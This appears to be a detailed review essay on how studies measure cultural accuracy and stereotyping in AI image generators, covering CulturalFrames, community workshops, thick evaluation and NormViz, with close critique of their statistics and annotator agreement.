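*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test of the stereotypical pull. It uses 1,831 sets of three prompts that describe the same scene without the attribute, with the stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite one, such as a mover, a male mover and a female mover. Multimodal models judged the images in place of human annotators.

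With the neutral prompts, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. These rates don't apply to prompts in general, because the researchers had kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. More usefully, the test showed that Qwen-Image often failed to follow prompts that contradicted its default. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in response to 31% of the requests for the opposite.

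OpenAI's GPT Image 2 defaulted to stereotypes even more strongly than Qwen-Image on the same neutral prompts, averaging 3.49 compared with 3.39 on a scale from 0 to 5. A generator can therefore follow prompts very well and still fall back on stereotypes when a prompt leaves something open. However, only 35 of the 1,831 scenes concern nationality, and in about nine out of ten neutral images for these scenes, the judges could see neither of the two attributes. The results are therefore much better evidence about gender, race and profession than about countries.

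## CulturalFrames: ratings by people from the country shown

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues had people from the country shown rate the images and explain in their own words what was wrong with them. Annotators for Jha and colleagues' ViSAGe instead ticked attributes on a list. Many of the CulturalFrames scenes involve customs, such as how children greet a grandfather, which are harder to list as attributes than objects such as sombreros.

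### From a guide to customs to 983 prompts

The customs come from the Cultural Atlas, a website that explains the cultures of Australia's migrant populations to other Australians. It draws on interviews with members of those communities. Nayak and colleagues used its entries on family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates for ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

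The researchers gave GPT-4o one paragraph of the Atlas at a time and had it write two short prompts. For example, GPT-4o wrote "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple" from a paragraph explaining that some Indians touch an elder's feet as a sign of respect. For etiquette, they told GPT-4o not to name the rule, so that the image generator would have to supply the right behaviour itself.

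GPT-4o and Gemini then discarded prompts that were too abstract, culturally wrong or impossible to draw. Finally, three people from the relevant country judged whether each prompt described something observable in their culture and fitted its values. The researchers kept the 983 prompts that at least two of the three accepted, with 90 to 110 per country.

About a third of the prompts concern important dates, so the benchmark overrepresents festivals relative to everyday life. The majority vote also favours widespread customs, because a small minority's practice stays in only if two of the three people recognise it.

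Four generators each produced one image per prompt: the open models Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 3, and OpenAI's GPT-Image. That would have made 3,932 images, but Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly because of rules against depicting children, and GPT-Image refused five. The resulting 3,637 images date from 2025, and several of the companies have since released newer generators.

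### Who rated the images

The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Annotators had to be natives and nationals of the country shown, have spent most of their first 18 years there, and still live there. The researchers dropped the residence requirement for China because too few people would have qualified.

These criteria are much stricter than Dalle Street's, which let US residents judge Burundian kitchens. But someone can grow up in a country without knowing the customs of every group in it. One Indian annotator faulted a picture of a Sikh classroom because "Girl Sikh children don't wear turbans". Some Sikh girls and women do wear them, which an Indian who isn't Sikh could easily not know. Prolific workers are also probably more urban and more comfortable with English than most people in India or Iran.

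### Explicit and implicit expectations

Annotators first rated how well the image matched the prompt, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a poor one. If they gave less than 1, they had to say whether the problem involved something explicit, something implicit or both, and explain it.

Explicit expectations come from the words of the prompt, while implicit ones come from knowing the occasion. The prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" explicitly calls for a bride and groom exchanging vows. Someone familiar with Hindu weddings would also look for the sacred fire and the priest, which the prompt doesn't mention. An image of a couple in red and gold, alone under an arch of flowers, might meet every explicit expectation and still look wrong to most Hindus.

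The distinction depends on what the prompt names, so it doesn't separate cultural errors from ordinary ones. A Polish annotator wrote that the dumplings in a picture were not pierogi, and a German annotator couldn't see the hug in "Casual hug between German friends at a cafe". Both faults were explicit because the prompts mentioned pierogi and a hug, but only the first required knowledge of Polish food to spot.

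### What the 44% means

Annotators gave less than full marks in 44% of ratings. The table lists their reasons and each reason's share of all ratings, calculated from the published figures.

| Fault | Share of ratings below 1 | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |
| Any explicit fault | 68.2% | 30% |
| Any implicit fault | 49.1% | 22% |

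The abstract of *CulturalFrames* gives the totals as 68% and 49%, which add up to more than 100% because ratings that cite both kinds of fault count towards each. Three ratings in ten reported that the image lacked something the prompt named. The paper's conclusion could be misread as putting this at two images in three, because it says that failures to meet explicit expectations averaged 68% "across models and countries".

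The 44% also includes every partial match, so it is not a count of failed images. The average scores for matching the prompt were 0.85 for GPT-Image, 0.79 for Imagen 3, 0.66 for Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for Flux. Half the faulty ratings cite only explicit faults, some as simple as a missing hug, so the share of ratings that show a cultural failure must be lower than 44%, though nobody has sorted the comments to find out how much lower.

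Another difficulty is that the annotators rated no photographs, so it isn't clear how often a real scene would get full marks. One Canadian complained that nothing in a generated picture of a Boxing Day queue suggested that the people were in Canada, but a photograph of a real queue outside an Ontario mall might well draw the same complaint. *Culture in Action* (2025), a later benchmark of social activities, included real images for three countries, so its scores for generated images can be compared with scores for real ones.

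The total number of ratings is also slightly uncertain. The paper reports 10,911, exactly three per image, but Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, counted 10,412 in the public release, with none for 60 of the images.

In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments concerned explicit faults. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most were about missing or wrong rituals, clothes or settings. Nayak and colleagues conclude that generators miss implicit expectations more often in Asia and the Middle East. That is plausible, but the prompts also differ between countries, and a prompt about a tea ceremony leaves more details implicit than one about a queue.

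### How often people saw stereotypes

Annotators also said whether each image showed a stereotype of their culture. The instructions define a stereotype of a culture as "a narrow, over-generalized belief, or inaccurate view of it", so the term covers false depictions as well as clichés.

Annotators flagged between 10% (Flux) and 16% (Stable Diffusion) of images, depending on the generator. They flagged images of Japan and Iran most often with all four generators. In the 300 prompts that Seo re-analysed, the rate was 26.4% for Iran, 21.8% for Japan and 15.4% for China, but only 4.4% for Canada. India (9.1%) and South Africa (7.8%) were below the average of about 12%, so the rates don't simply follow a split between Western and non-Western countries.

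Each group of annotators saw only images of its own country, which makes these rates hard to compare. Iranians may have seen more stereotyped images than Canadians, or they may have been quicker to object. Annotators in Asian countries also tended to give lower marks for image quality, which is some reason to suspect that stricter judging explains at least part of the difference. If all ten groups had rated a few of the same images, the researchers could have estimated how strict each group was.

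Stereotype flags correlated only weakly with the overall score (−0.21), compared with 0.68 for matching the prompt. Nayak and colleagues infer that stereotypes had less effect on people's overall opinion of an image. But the weak correlation is poor evidence that people don't mind stereotypes. For the overall score, people were instructed to rate "how well do you think the image reflects the prompt", which nearly repeats the question about matching. An Iranian who resented a cliché could still give the image a 5 for reflecting the prompt. Stereotype flags were also rare, which limits how strong the correlation can be.

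The researchers warn that showing annotators one image per prompt makes stereotypes hard to identify, since annotators can't see what a generator repeats. Their own test suggests that repetition is likely. They generated four images per prompt with Flux, and the average set contained only 1.5 effectively different images, as measured by the Vendi score, a measure of variety.

The researchers also looked at four images for each of 20 prompts where annotators had found a cultural fault. For every prompt, at least three of the four images had the same fault. When the prompt described visitors removing their shoes at a Hindu temple, all four images showed people walking in with their shoes on. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that one image per prompt is enough to find errors. But it also suggests that the 10% to 16% figure understates stereotyping, because annotators never saw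 the repetition. Community evaluations have found much higher rates.

### Two readings of low agreement

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for matching the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. An alpha of 0.32 means that annotators disagreed 68% as much as they would have by chance. Krippendorff suggested a minimum of about 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. Nayak and colleagues point out that their values are in line with similar studies. By country, alpha for matching the prompt ranged from 0.24 to 0.42, compared with 0.09 to 0.58 in CUBE. Low agreement is therefore normal in the field, but it may still be a problem.

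*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the two possible causes of low agreement noise (errors in the measurement) and signal (real differences of view). *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts both into one model:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared view of item *j*, and δᵢⱼ is how far annotator *i*'s view departs from it. The recorded rating is μᵢⱼ plus an error. Suppose most Poles would give a picture of a Christmas Eve supper a 1, but one woman would always give it 0.5 because her family sets the table differently. Her δ is −0.5, which reflects a real disagreement. If she instead gave it 0.5 on Monday and 1 on Thursday, the difference between her two ratings would be error.

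The annotators' comments are good evidence that some of the disagreement in their scores is noise. Two Poles agreed that the dumplings in one picture were not pierogi, but one gave the image 0 and the other 0.5. Two Chinese annotators agreed that a porridge was not the kind eaten at the Laba Festival, and their scores differed in the same way. Both pairs agreed about the food and disagreed only about how much a wrong dish matters on a three-point scale. Nayak and colleagues regard such cases as natural differences in sensitivity rather than noise, but the difference is noise for anyone who wants to know whether the generator can draw pierogi. Agreement was lowest for image quality, which mostly concerns things like extra fingers and wrong shadows, so cultural differences can't explain much of the disagreement there.

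The evidence for real differences between age groups and between sexes is more mixed. When rating how well images matched the prompt, annotators aged 45 and over gave an average of 0.68, while those aged 18 to 24 gave 0.75. In Chile, women averaged 0.80 and men 0.68. The researchers compare these gaps with the 0.01 gap they got by splitting the ratings at random. This comparison overstates the evidence for group differences, because a random split puts some of each person's ratings on both sides, so differences in how strictly people rate cancel out. Splitting by age or sex puts all of a person's ratings on one side, so a few strict men could produce the whole gap in Chile. A fairer test would randomly assign people, rather than individual ratings, to groups.

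Better evidence comes from *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of text in which people from five Arab regions rated how culturally appropriate language models' answers were and gave reasons. The researchers examined the 50 answers with the most disagreement, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. The written reasons supported all but a few of the ratings. Raters mostly disagreed because they had incompatible standards, typically over whether a good answer should take an openly Arab-Islamic stance or give an even-handed account. These are the most extreme cases out of 9,738, so they don't show what causes ordinary half-point differences.

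Each reading is probably right for some images in *CulturalFrames*. The instructions encourage annotators to look for implicit details from their own experience, which makes real differences more likely. Recruiting a varied group also tends to lower agreement, as Nayak and colleagues note. But the study can't show how much of the disagreement is of each kind, because it doesn't report any test where the same person rated the same image twice. *Culture in Action* repeated some questions to check whether annotators were consistent.

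The two readings call for different remedies. If the disagreement is noise, more annotators will help. Treating alpha as the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is roughly:

*k*α ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

With three annotators and an alpha of 0.32, this gives 0.96/1.64 = 0.59. Reaching 0.8 would take nine annotators per image. The score of any single image is therefore unreliable, but averages over the hundreds of images for one generator are much steadier, so GPT-Image's lead over Flux is reliable.

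If the disagreement is real, using nine annotators would make the average more precise, but their opinions would still conflict. It would then be better to publish all the ratings with the reasons for them.

### Automatic metrics against people

Researchers often use automatic metrics because human ratings are slow and expensive. Nayak and colleagues tested several on the same images. CLIPScore compares the embeddings of the image and the prompt. TIFA turns the prompt into questions and has a model answer them from the image, so it can check only what the prompt names. VIEScore asks GPT-4o for a score and a written reason. UnifiedReward is a smaller multimodal model trained on human ratings of many kinds of images.

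On how well images matched the prompt, UnifiedReward's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings, the highest of any metric, followed by VIEScore at 0.30. The correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 0.38. The best metrics look nearly as good as a person only because people agree so little. If the researchers compared the metrics with the average of three people's ratings, the gap is wider than it looks, because averages are less noisy. A fourth person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.50 with such an average.

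The model that UnifiedReward was built from reached only 0.17. UnifiedReward's additional training had no particular focus on culture, so much of the improvement may come from learning how people use a rating scale.

VIEScore's explanations matched people's poorly. For images in which at least two annotators had explained a fault, four language models rated from 1 to 5 how well VIEScore's explanation covered the annotators' complaints. The average rating was 2.19, where 2 means that the explanation covered only a small part of the complaints. In one picture of a Japanese family at New Year, an annotator noticed whitened faces, oddly held chopsticks and food that looked like sushi instead of *osechi-ryori*, the traditional New Year dishes. VIEScore's explanation praised the kimonos and described the *osechi-ryori* as prominent. In another picture, an annotator saw a generic Catholic church,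 but VIEScore's explanation described it as a close match for Brazil's Aparecida shrine.

Giving VIEScore the human annotators' guidelines slightly raised its correlation, to 0.32, and the score for its explanations, to 2.37. The researchers also had Gemini add cultural details to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country, and the average VIEScore of Flux's images rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. This is weak evidence that the images improved, because no people rated the new ones. Urman and colleagues found that longer prompts can bring in clichés, and a metric that gives kimonos high scores may give those clichés high scores too.

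Seo found some evidence of this trade-off. CLIP chose the best match from three or four images for each prompt. Annotators had reported missing explicit elements 11 percentage points less often in CLIP's choices than in random ones, but had flagged stereotypes 2.6 points more often. A smaller version of CLIP showed no clear increase in stereotypes, so the effect may not be general. Multimodal models used as judges have other faults, such as favouring whichever image comes first.

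Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a model on pairs of images from *CulturalFrames* and their human ratings. It chose the image that people preferred in 83.5% of test pairs, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for CLIPScore, where guessing would give 50%. However, they had removed the 9% of pairs with the smallest differences in human scores, and the other metrics were not trained on this data. The model may also have learned these annotators' tastes, in which case it would do less well with new annotators.

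### Comparing with photographs

Annotators in *CulturalFrames* had only their own knowledge to compare the images with. For CultDiff, the benchmark in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues put three real photographs beside each generated image of a dish, garment or landmark. Three annotators from each of ten countries rated the images from 1 to 5 for similarity to the photographs, match to the description and realism. The photographs give everyone the same standard and make specific errors easier to see, such as Azerbaijani clothes that look Uzbek or Kyrgyz. Agreement was still very low, with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.07 to 0.17. The low agreement is hard to interpret because annotators from the same country were often rating images from different generators. The United States tended to score highest and Ethiopia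 and Azerbaijan often scored low, but the difference between well-represented and underrepresented countries was not statistically significant.

Photographic references also have a drawback, because an accurate image may not resemble the three reference photographs. The researchers collected the photographs from Bing, and an image search tends to return the most familiar version of a thing. If all three show the cliché, an accurate picture of a less familiar version will score badly. Photographs are more useful for things with a fairly fixed appearance, such as a named building, than for customs, since an annotator can't learn from three pictures of Indian families whom a grandchild should greet first.

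## Community workshops: what people say about images of their own culture

The annotators for *CulturalFrames* worked alone, and each saw one image per prompt from each generator. Kiden and colleagues had small groups of people from the same country look at several images for each prompt and then talk about them. They had planned to turn a long list of cultural elements, from hairstyles to kinship terms, into a benchmark. But in workshops with 34 people in the spring of 2025, participants who knew cultural studies warned against a universal test, and the researchers dropped the plan.

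### Three people per country

The evaluation covered Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda, the home countries of members of the research team. The researchers wrote 13 prompts, such as "Generate an image of a person in [your country]". Other prompts covered families, breakfasts, schools, transport, birthday parties and mythical figures. The researchers used Google's Gemini app to make three images per prompt, giving 39 images for each country and 312 in total.

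Before rating the images, evaluators wrote a short statement about who they were, and then noted what they expected an image to include and leave out. They then judged how well each image responded to the prompt, reflected real life and made sense as a whole, whether it contained stereotypes or anything demeaning, and how it made them feel. A group discussion followed.

Team members judged the images of their own countries and recruited 16 outside evaluators from the same cultures, mostly through people they could easily reach. The paper reports two or three outside evaluators per country, but 16 people in eight groups means exactly two each, so three people, including the team member, judged each country's images.

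### Stereotypes with and without insult

The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and found about half of those demeaning. Their judgments of whether an image was stereotypical and whether it was demeaning differed most clearly in Uganda and Switzerland.

The Ugandan group called 60% of its images demeaning, more than any other group did. The images showed only rural places and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator objected that a Ugandan house needn't be a grass-thatched hut in 2025. Another worried that such pictures would deter tourists and hurt the economy.

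The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image but found none of the images demeaning. They said the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. Both groups thought about tourism but came to opposite conclusions. Kiden and colleagues link this difference to power, since the Swiss felt that their country had more control over how others see it.

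A count of stereotypes would therefore rank Switzerland as the worst case, although its evaluators were the least offended. Switzerland also ranked near the top on Urman and colleagues' flattening score, which measures how often prompt rewriting adds the same few words for a country. This is some evidence that generators' output about Switzerland is repetitive, though the score was calculated for other systems. It also doesn't measure whether people mind the stereotypes.

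Participants' feelings didn't closely follow their other ratings either. Many of the Irish family pictures contained alcohol. The Irish group laughed at them and gave fairly positive emotional ratings, but in the discussion they described the drinks as a series of small slights. Irish participants living abroad reacted more negatively to the repeated pints of Guinness than those in Ireland, because they had encountered the same joke in person.

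Birthday parties got the worst ratings of any subject. The Irish ones showed leprechaun hats and shamrocks, which are associated with St Patrick's Day, not birthdays. Breakfasts did much better, with 15% rated as demeaning.

### How the make-up of a group changes the verdict

Kiden and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group. The table shows six of the eight groups. The average covers all seven rating questions.

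| Group | Reflects real life | Demeaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Switzerland | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Uganda | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Mexico | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| South Korea | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Pakistan had the highest average, 0.53, and Kazakhstan averaged 0.36.

The Swiss group's average alpha of 0.29 is misleading. Everyone in the group said that every image was stereotypical and that none was demeaning. Alpha is undefined when answers don't vary, because expected disagreement is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Kiden and colleagues enter it as 1.00 for both questions. Without those two values, the average falls to 0.01.

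The Ugandan figure also needs care, because the three evaluators called 60% of the images demeaning overall but hardly agreed on which ones (alpha = 0.09). On whether images were stereotypical, alpha was 0.11 in Mexico, 0.01 in Ireland and −0.35 in Nigeria. These low values are less concerning because the answers were lopsided, which lowers alpha.

The discussions explain some of the disagreement. One image of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen, which are German. The two French-speaking evaluators rated its coherence 5 and 4 out of 5, and the only German-speaking one rated it 1. The average is 3.3, and a majority vote would have passed the image. With two German speakers rating it 1 and one French speaker rating it 5, the average would have been 2.3 and the image would have failed. German is the main language of most Swiss people, so that group would have been closer to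 the population.

In the Nigerian group, the two men saw nothing demeaning in an image of a person in Nigeria, and one of them was strongly satisfied with it. The only woman, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning and unsatisfactory. The group rated 3% of its images as demeaning. If all three people rated every image, that is about four answers out of 117.

In the South Korean group, the youngest evaluator objected to a face with double eyelids, which she associated with the country's harsh beauty standards. The other two evaluators, both 57, did not object.

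Kiden and colleagues suggest that sex and age may account for these differences, but it's impossible to tell from a comparison of one person with two others. The Nigerian woman also lived in a different place from the men, and she may have been harder to please. The lederhosen case is stronger, because the German speaker drew on knowledge that the others probably lacked, and anyone can check whether lederhosen are Swiss.

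### Why the rate is so much higher than in CulturalFrames

Annotators for *CulturalFrames* flagged stereotypes in 10% to 16% of images, depending on the generator. The rate in the workshops was about five to seven times as high, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Repetition is easier to notice when people see three images per prompt, such as three thatched huts in a row. The Gemini app may have exaggerated the repetition. Kiden and colleagues noticed that images made from similar prompts within a short time were unusually alike, and they suspect the app was reusing parts of recent results.

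Writing down expectations first probably raised the rate too, because someone who has just written that a family in Kampala might live in a flat has something specific to compare the picture with. The exercise may also have made evaluators more alert to clichés, since it was partly meant to prepare for the discussion of stereotypes.

The groups were also small, so one strict person could change a country's result a lot. Suppose three evaluators flag 90%, 60% and 30% of the images, which averages 60%. If someone who flags 30% replaces the strictest evaluator, the average falls to 40%. People who agree to attend a workshop on cultural representation may also care more about the subject than people paid to rate images online. A third of the evaluators were members of the research team, some of whom state in the paper that the risks of image generators may outweigh the benefits.

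Two of the 13 prompts contained the word "typical" and two the word "traditional", which invites clichés. Those words can't fully explain the overall figure, because even if every image from those four prompts was stereotypical, more than 60% of the others must have been as well. The lack of detail in the prompts may matter more. A prompt for "a person in Uganda" leaves nearly everything to the generator, while the prompts in *CulturalFrames* described particular scenes.

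The two studies covered different countries and used different systems, so the rates can't be compared directly. The higher figure is the better guide to what the generator does if the gap comes mostly from showing several images together, but the lower figure is better if the gap comes mostly from who the evaluators were. Showing one group the images one at a time and another group the same images in threes would help show which explanation is right.

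### Thick and thin evaluation

Kiden and colleagues took part of their approach from Qadri and colleagues, who argue for "thick evaluations". The term goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who illustrated the idea with a wink. A thin description of a wink includes only the fact that someone closed one eye, while a thick description includes what she meant by it, for instance that she was letting a friend in on a joke. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made thick description a central idea of his field.

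Qadri and colleagues consider most tests of cultural representation thin, because the tests check what is visible in an image against a fixed standard. In a thick evaluation, people explain what an image of their culture means to them and decide what matters in it.

They developed the idea with 37 people: 15 in India, 11 in Pakistan and 11 in Sri Lanka. The participants wrote prompts based on their own lives, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and commented on the resulting images alone. The researchers deliberately did not define a good representation. The participants then met in workshops that lasted about four hours. From these discussions, Qadri and colleagues drew five dimensions that people used when judging an image:

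- Incorrectness is getting a specific thing wrong. Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has one particular shape, and participants couldn't get the generator to draw it.
- Missingness is the absence of things people expect. One participant pointed out that the images of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach.
- Specificity is whether details belong to the right group within a country. One participant could tell a Marathi sari from saris worn elsewhere in India.
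- Coherence is whether the parts of a scene belong together. An image of a press club in Pakistan showed women in jewellery who seemed to be at a picnic, but a participant said that women go there to protest.
- Connotation is what an image suggests. Pakistani participants objected that all the men had beards, which to them reflected a Western idea of Pakistan.

A single accuracy score works reasonably well for the Lotus Tower, because there is only one tower to compare an image with. It would probably miss the problem with the press club, where the building, jewellery and clothes could all be accurate. It would also miss the beards, since many Pakistani men have one and no single picture of a bearded man is wrong. Averaging the five dimensions into one score wouldn't help much either. An image with the wrong tower and one with the wrong behaviour could get the same score, though developers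 would have to fix them differently.

However, evaluation may not need workshops to cover the five dimensions. The annotators for *CulturalFrames* worked alone and still reported missing rituals and clothes that didn't suit the occasion. Researchers could also add a question about each dimension to an ordinary survey.

Group discussion adds knowledge that individual participants lack. When the Pakistani group talked about the holiday Nauroz, one person described ten days of celebrations in Skardu, with contests where people try to break each other's eggs. Another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. Without the discussion, the second person might have marked an accurate picture of the holiday as wrong.

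The workshops also bring out disagreements about what an image ought to show, which more knowledge can't resolve. Some Pakistani participants wanted images of women in Western clothes, so that the country wouldn't look backward. Another participant argued that pictures should show the wider culture rather than a small minority of women. One wanted street scenes to keep the stray cats and electricity poles, but said an ambassador would prefer to leave them out. A Kashmiri participant objected to adding women in hijabs as a remedy for stereotypes, which is common. It may make a set of Western images more diverse, but in Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, she wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and people of other faiths as well.

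An accuracy score can't resolve this disagreement, because every picture could be accurate. Producing several images can ease it. One participant suggested that one picture in four could show a woman from what he called a modern society, but someone would still have to choose the proportions.

### Can a few people speak for a culture?

AlKhamissi and colleagues use the term "representation fallacy" for the assumption that a few annotators can represent a group's norms. They set out to examine 20 benchmarks, but their table lists 21 and marks 16 as having this problem.

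They argue that an annotator's answers reflect that person's own relationship to a culture, which depends on factors such as class, gender, generation and religion. Researchers often hide these differences by taking a majority vote and treating the result as the correct answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues classify six benchmarks as assuming a consensus in this way. Anthropologists generally regard disagreement about norms as an ordinary part of a culture, so a benchmark that removes it misrepresents both the culture and the annotators.

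The Swiss lederhosen example shows the same problem with images. The criticism also applies to community workshops, because three Swiss people in a workshop represent Switzerland no better than three working alone. But workshop participants can explain their reasons, which makes it easier to see whom they don't speak for.

There are strong objections to relying on workshops, because the samples are small and far from random. For an earlier study, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. Participants had to speak English, and 17 were academic researchers. The organisers acknowledge that the groups may mostly reflect the views of upper-class city dwellers.

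Work on other kinds of ratings suggests how far such numbers fall short of what a reliable statistical test requires. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters per item such a test needs. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each person's consistent way of rating. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters each handled their own batch. Kiden and colleagues' design resembles the second case, since each group judged only its own country, but with three raters instead of 20. Images could well require a different number.

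Workshops also take a lot of money and time. Each participant in the 2023 study received the local equivalent of $300 and reviewed 16 to 20 images from four or five prompts. By comparison, the annotators for Dalle Street got a $20 gift card. The 2025 workshops covered three countries and took nearly 150 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation. A developer who wanted to do the same for every country, and for several communities within each, would have to start again whenever a new model came out.

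Repeating a discussion is difficult even with the same people, because the first discussion changes how they see things. A Sri Lankan participant expected everyone to have a keener eye the next time. That is good for the participants, but if the same group judged a newer generator more harshly, nobody could tell whether the images had got worse or the evaluators had got better at finding faults.

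Thin measures avoid most of these difficulties, and they can show patterns that no single group could see, such as the regional differences in offensiveness that Jha and colleagues found. A workshop in Lahore, for example, can't show whether a generator portrays Pakistan worse than Peru. Qadri and colleagues accept much of this, citing anthropologists who defend thin description as a starting point and a way to see broader structures. They do not claim that their own results generalise beyond the people they worked with.

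These objections are strong when workshops are used to estimate rates, but much weaker when they are used to find errors. Three Ugandans aren't enough to establish that 60% of Gemini's images of Uganda are demeaning, or that Ugandans in general would think so. But one Swiss German can point out Bavarian lederhosen, and three Ugandans can notice that prompts for "Kampala" produce images of villages. A researcher could then generate a thousand images of Kampala and count how many show thatched roofs.

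### Turning discussions into measurements

Qadri and colleagues propose using thin methods for facts with a clear answer, such as the shape of a landmark, and thick methods for norms, social relations and connotations. They add that researchers still need to test which dimensions suit which method.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) went further by using workshops to write the thin test. They met with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK and 17 people from the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Kerala. Each group discussed images of two objects. These included a guide cane and a *mridangam*, a South Indian drum. The researchers turned the most widely shared views into short lists of yes/no criteria. For example, a guide cane must have white sections and must not look like a wooden walking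 stick. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

Workshop participants shared preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille, can have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, because they show that braille matters. GPT-4o's own criteria required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

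The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the community's criteria to 50 new images of each object. It agreed with a member of the research team on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. But most of the images were bad, so simply rejecting every image would have done as well or better for five of the six objects, all except the guide cane. Only 10% of the *mridangam* images passed the human check, for example, so rejecting them all would have given 90% agreement, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged colours well but often failed on shapes and arrangements, such as whether the dots formed valid braille, and participants cared a lot about many of these details.

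*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses ratings from community representatives instead of the written criteria. Three organisations of disabled people, two in Kenya and one in the United States, each chose 400 real photographs that showed their members as they wanted to be seen. One representative from each organisation then rated generated images from 1 to 5, with a target of about 300, and the researchers trained a small multimodal model on each person's ratings.

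The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the trained models' scores for new images with the representatives' scores. A tau of 1 means that both sets of scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The trained models reached 0.22 for blind and partially sighted Kenyans, 0.35 for Kenyans of short stature and 0.50 for the American organisation of little people, compared with 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 for the best ready-made metric. Differences of this size could be due to chance. When used as a filter, the trained models let through 20% to 50% of the images that the representatives had rated as poor and 69% to 90% of the good ones.

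The researchers say the representatives had consulted their members before rating anything, so they spoke with the organisation's authority, much as an elected official does. This is their answer to the concern that relying on one person seems like a clear case of the representation fallacy. Consulting members is a reasonable basis for deciding how an organisation wants others to portray them, but it doesn't show how many would agree with a particular rating. The trained model also can't learn about disagreements that the ratings don't contain.

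Johnson and colleagues lost disagreements in a different way. Their participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images, and the researchers left the most contested criteria out of the final lists, including whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. The researchers acknowledge that these omissions risk favouring the dominant view. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record such disputes, along with people's reasons and information about who they are. For the guide cane, a benchmark could keep the red tape on the list, mark it as contested, and publish one score that allows it and one that doesn't.

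## NormViz: testing whether models recognise local norms in images

In *CulturalFrames* and the community workshops, people judged images made by generators. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) uses people's judgments as the correct answers in a test of multimodal models. Its benchmark, NormViz-Bench, tests whether a model can tell what people in a country would think of the behaviour in a picture, whereas a model can do well on Dalle Street by recognising objects such as a ger.

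The researchers' main example is a gift at a celebration in Japan. In one image, a guest gives a ceramic plate with four koi on it, and in the other, a plate with three. The Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds like the word for death, so the first gift counts as offensive and the second as neutral. A model could describe both images correctly and still not recognise that one gift is offensive.

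The model receives one image at a time, with the name of the country, and chooses one of three labels. "Follow" means the behaviour is culturally meaningful, "Avoid" means it is inappropriate or offensive, and "Benign" means it is neutral.

Turning a norm into a picture can easily make it broader. Scroope, in *Japanese Culture*, writes that many people and institutions in Japan avoid numbers containing four. According to the travel page *Giving Gifts*, people usually avoid gifts in sets of four, and *A Basic Guide to Japanese Etiquette* applies the rule to gifts of money. None of these guides mentions the number of fish on a single plate. Some Japanese people may well object to four koi, but the only way to find out is to ask them.

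### From written norms to pairs of images

Yerukola and colleagues started with 7,463 written norms for 16 countries, taken from three text benchmarks: 5,783 from NormAd, 1,501 from SafeWorld and 179 from CulturalBench. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) drew on the Cultural Atlas, the website for Australians that also supplied the customs in *CulturalFrames*. Most of the norms are therefore ones that somebody thought an Australian would need explained. Rao and colleagues had workers from the United States, Mexico and India check whether the rules in 300 items followed from the Atlas, but not whether people in the country observe them.

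GPT-4o split the norms into single behaviours and scored each from 0 to 10 for how easily a viewer could see it in one image. The researchers kept those scoring at least 7. They dropped a norm about the bride's family giving a Japanese tea set, for example, because a picture can't easily show which family gave it. The final benchmark covers 1,140 norms.

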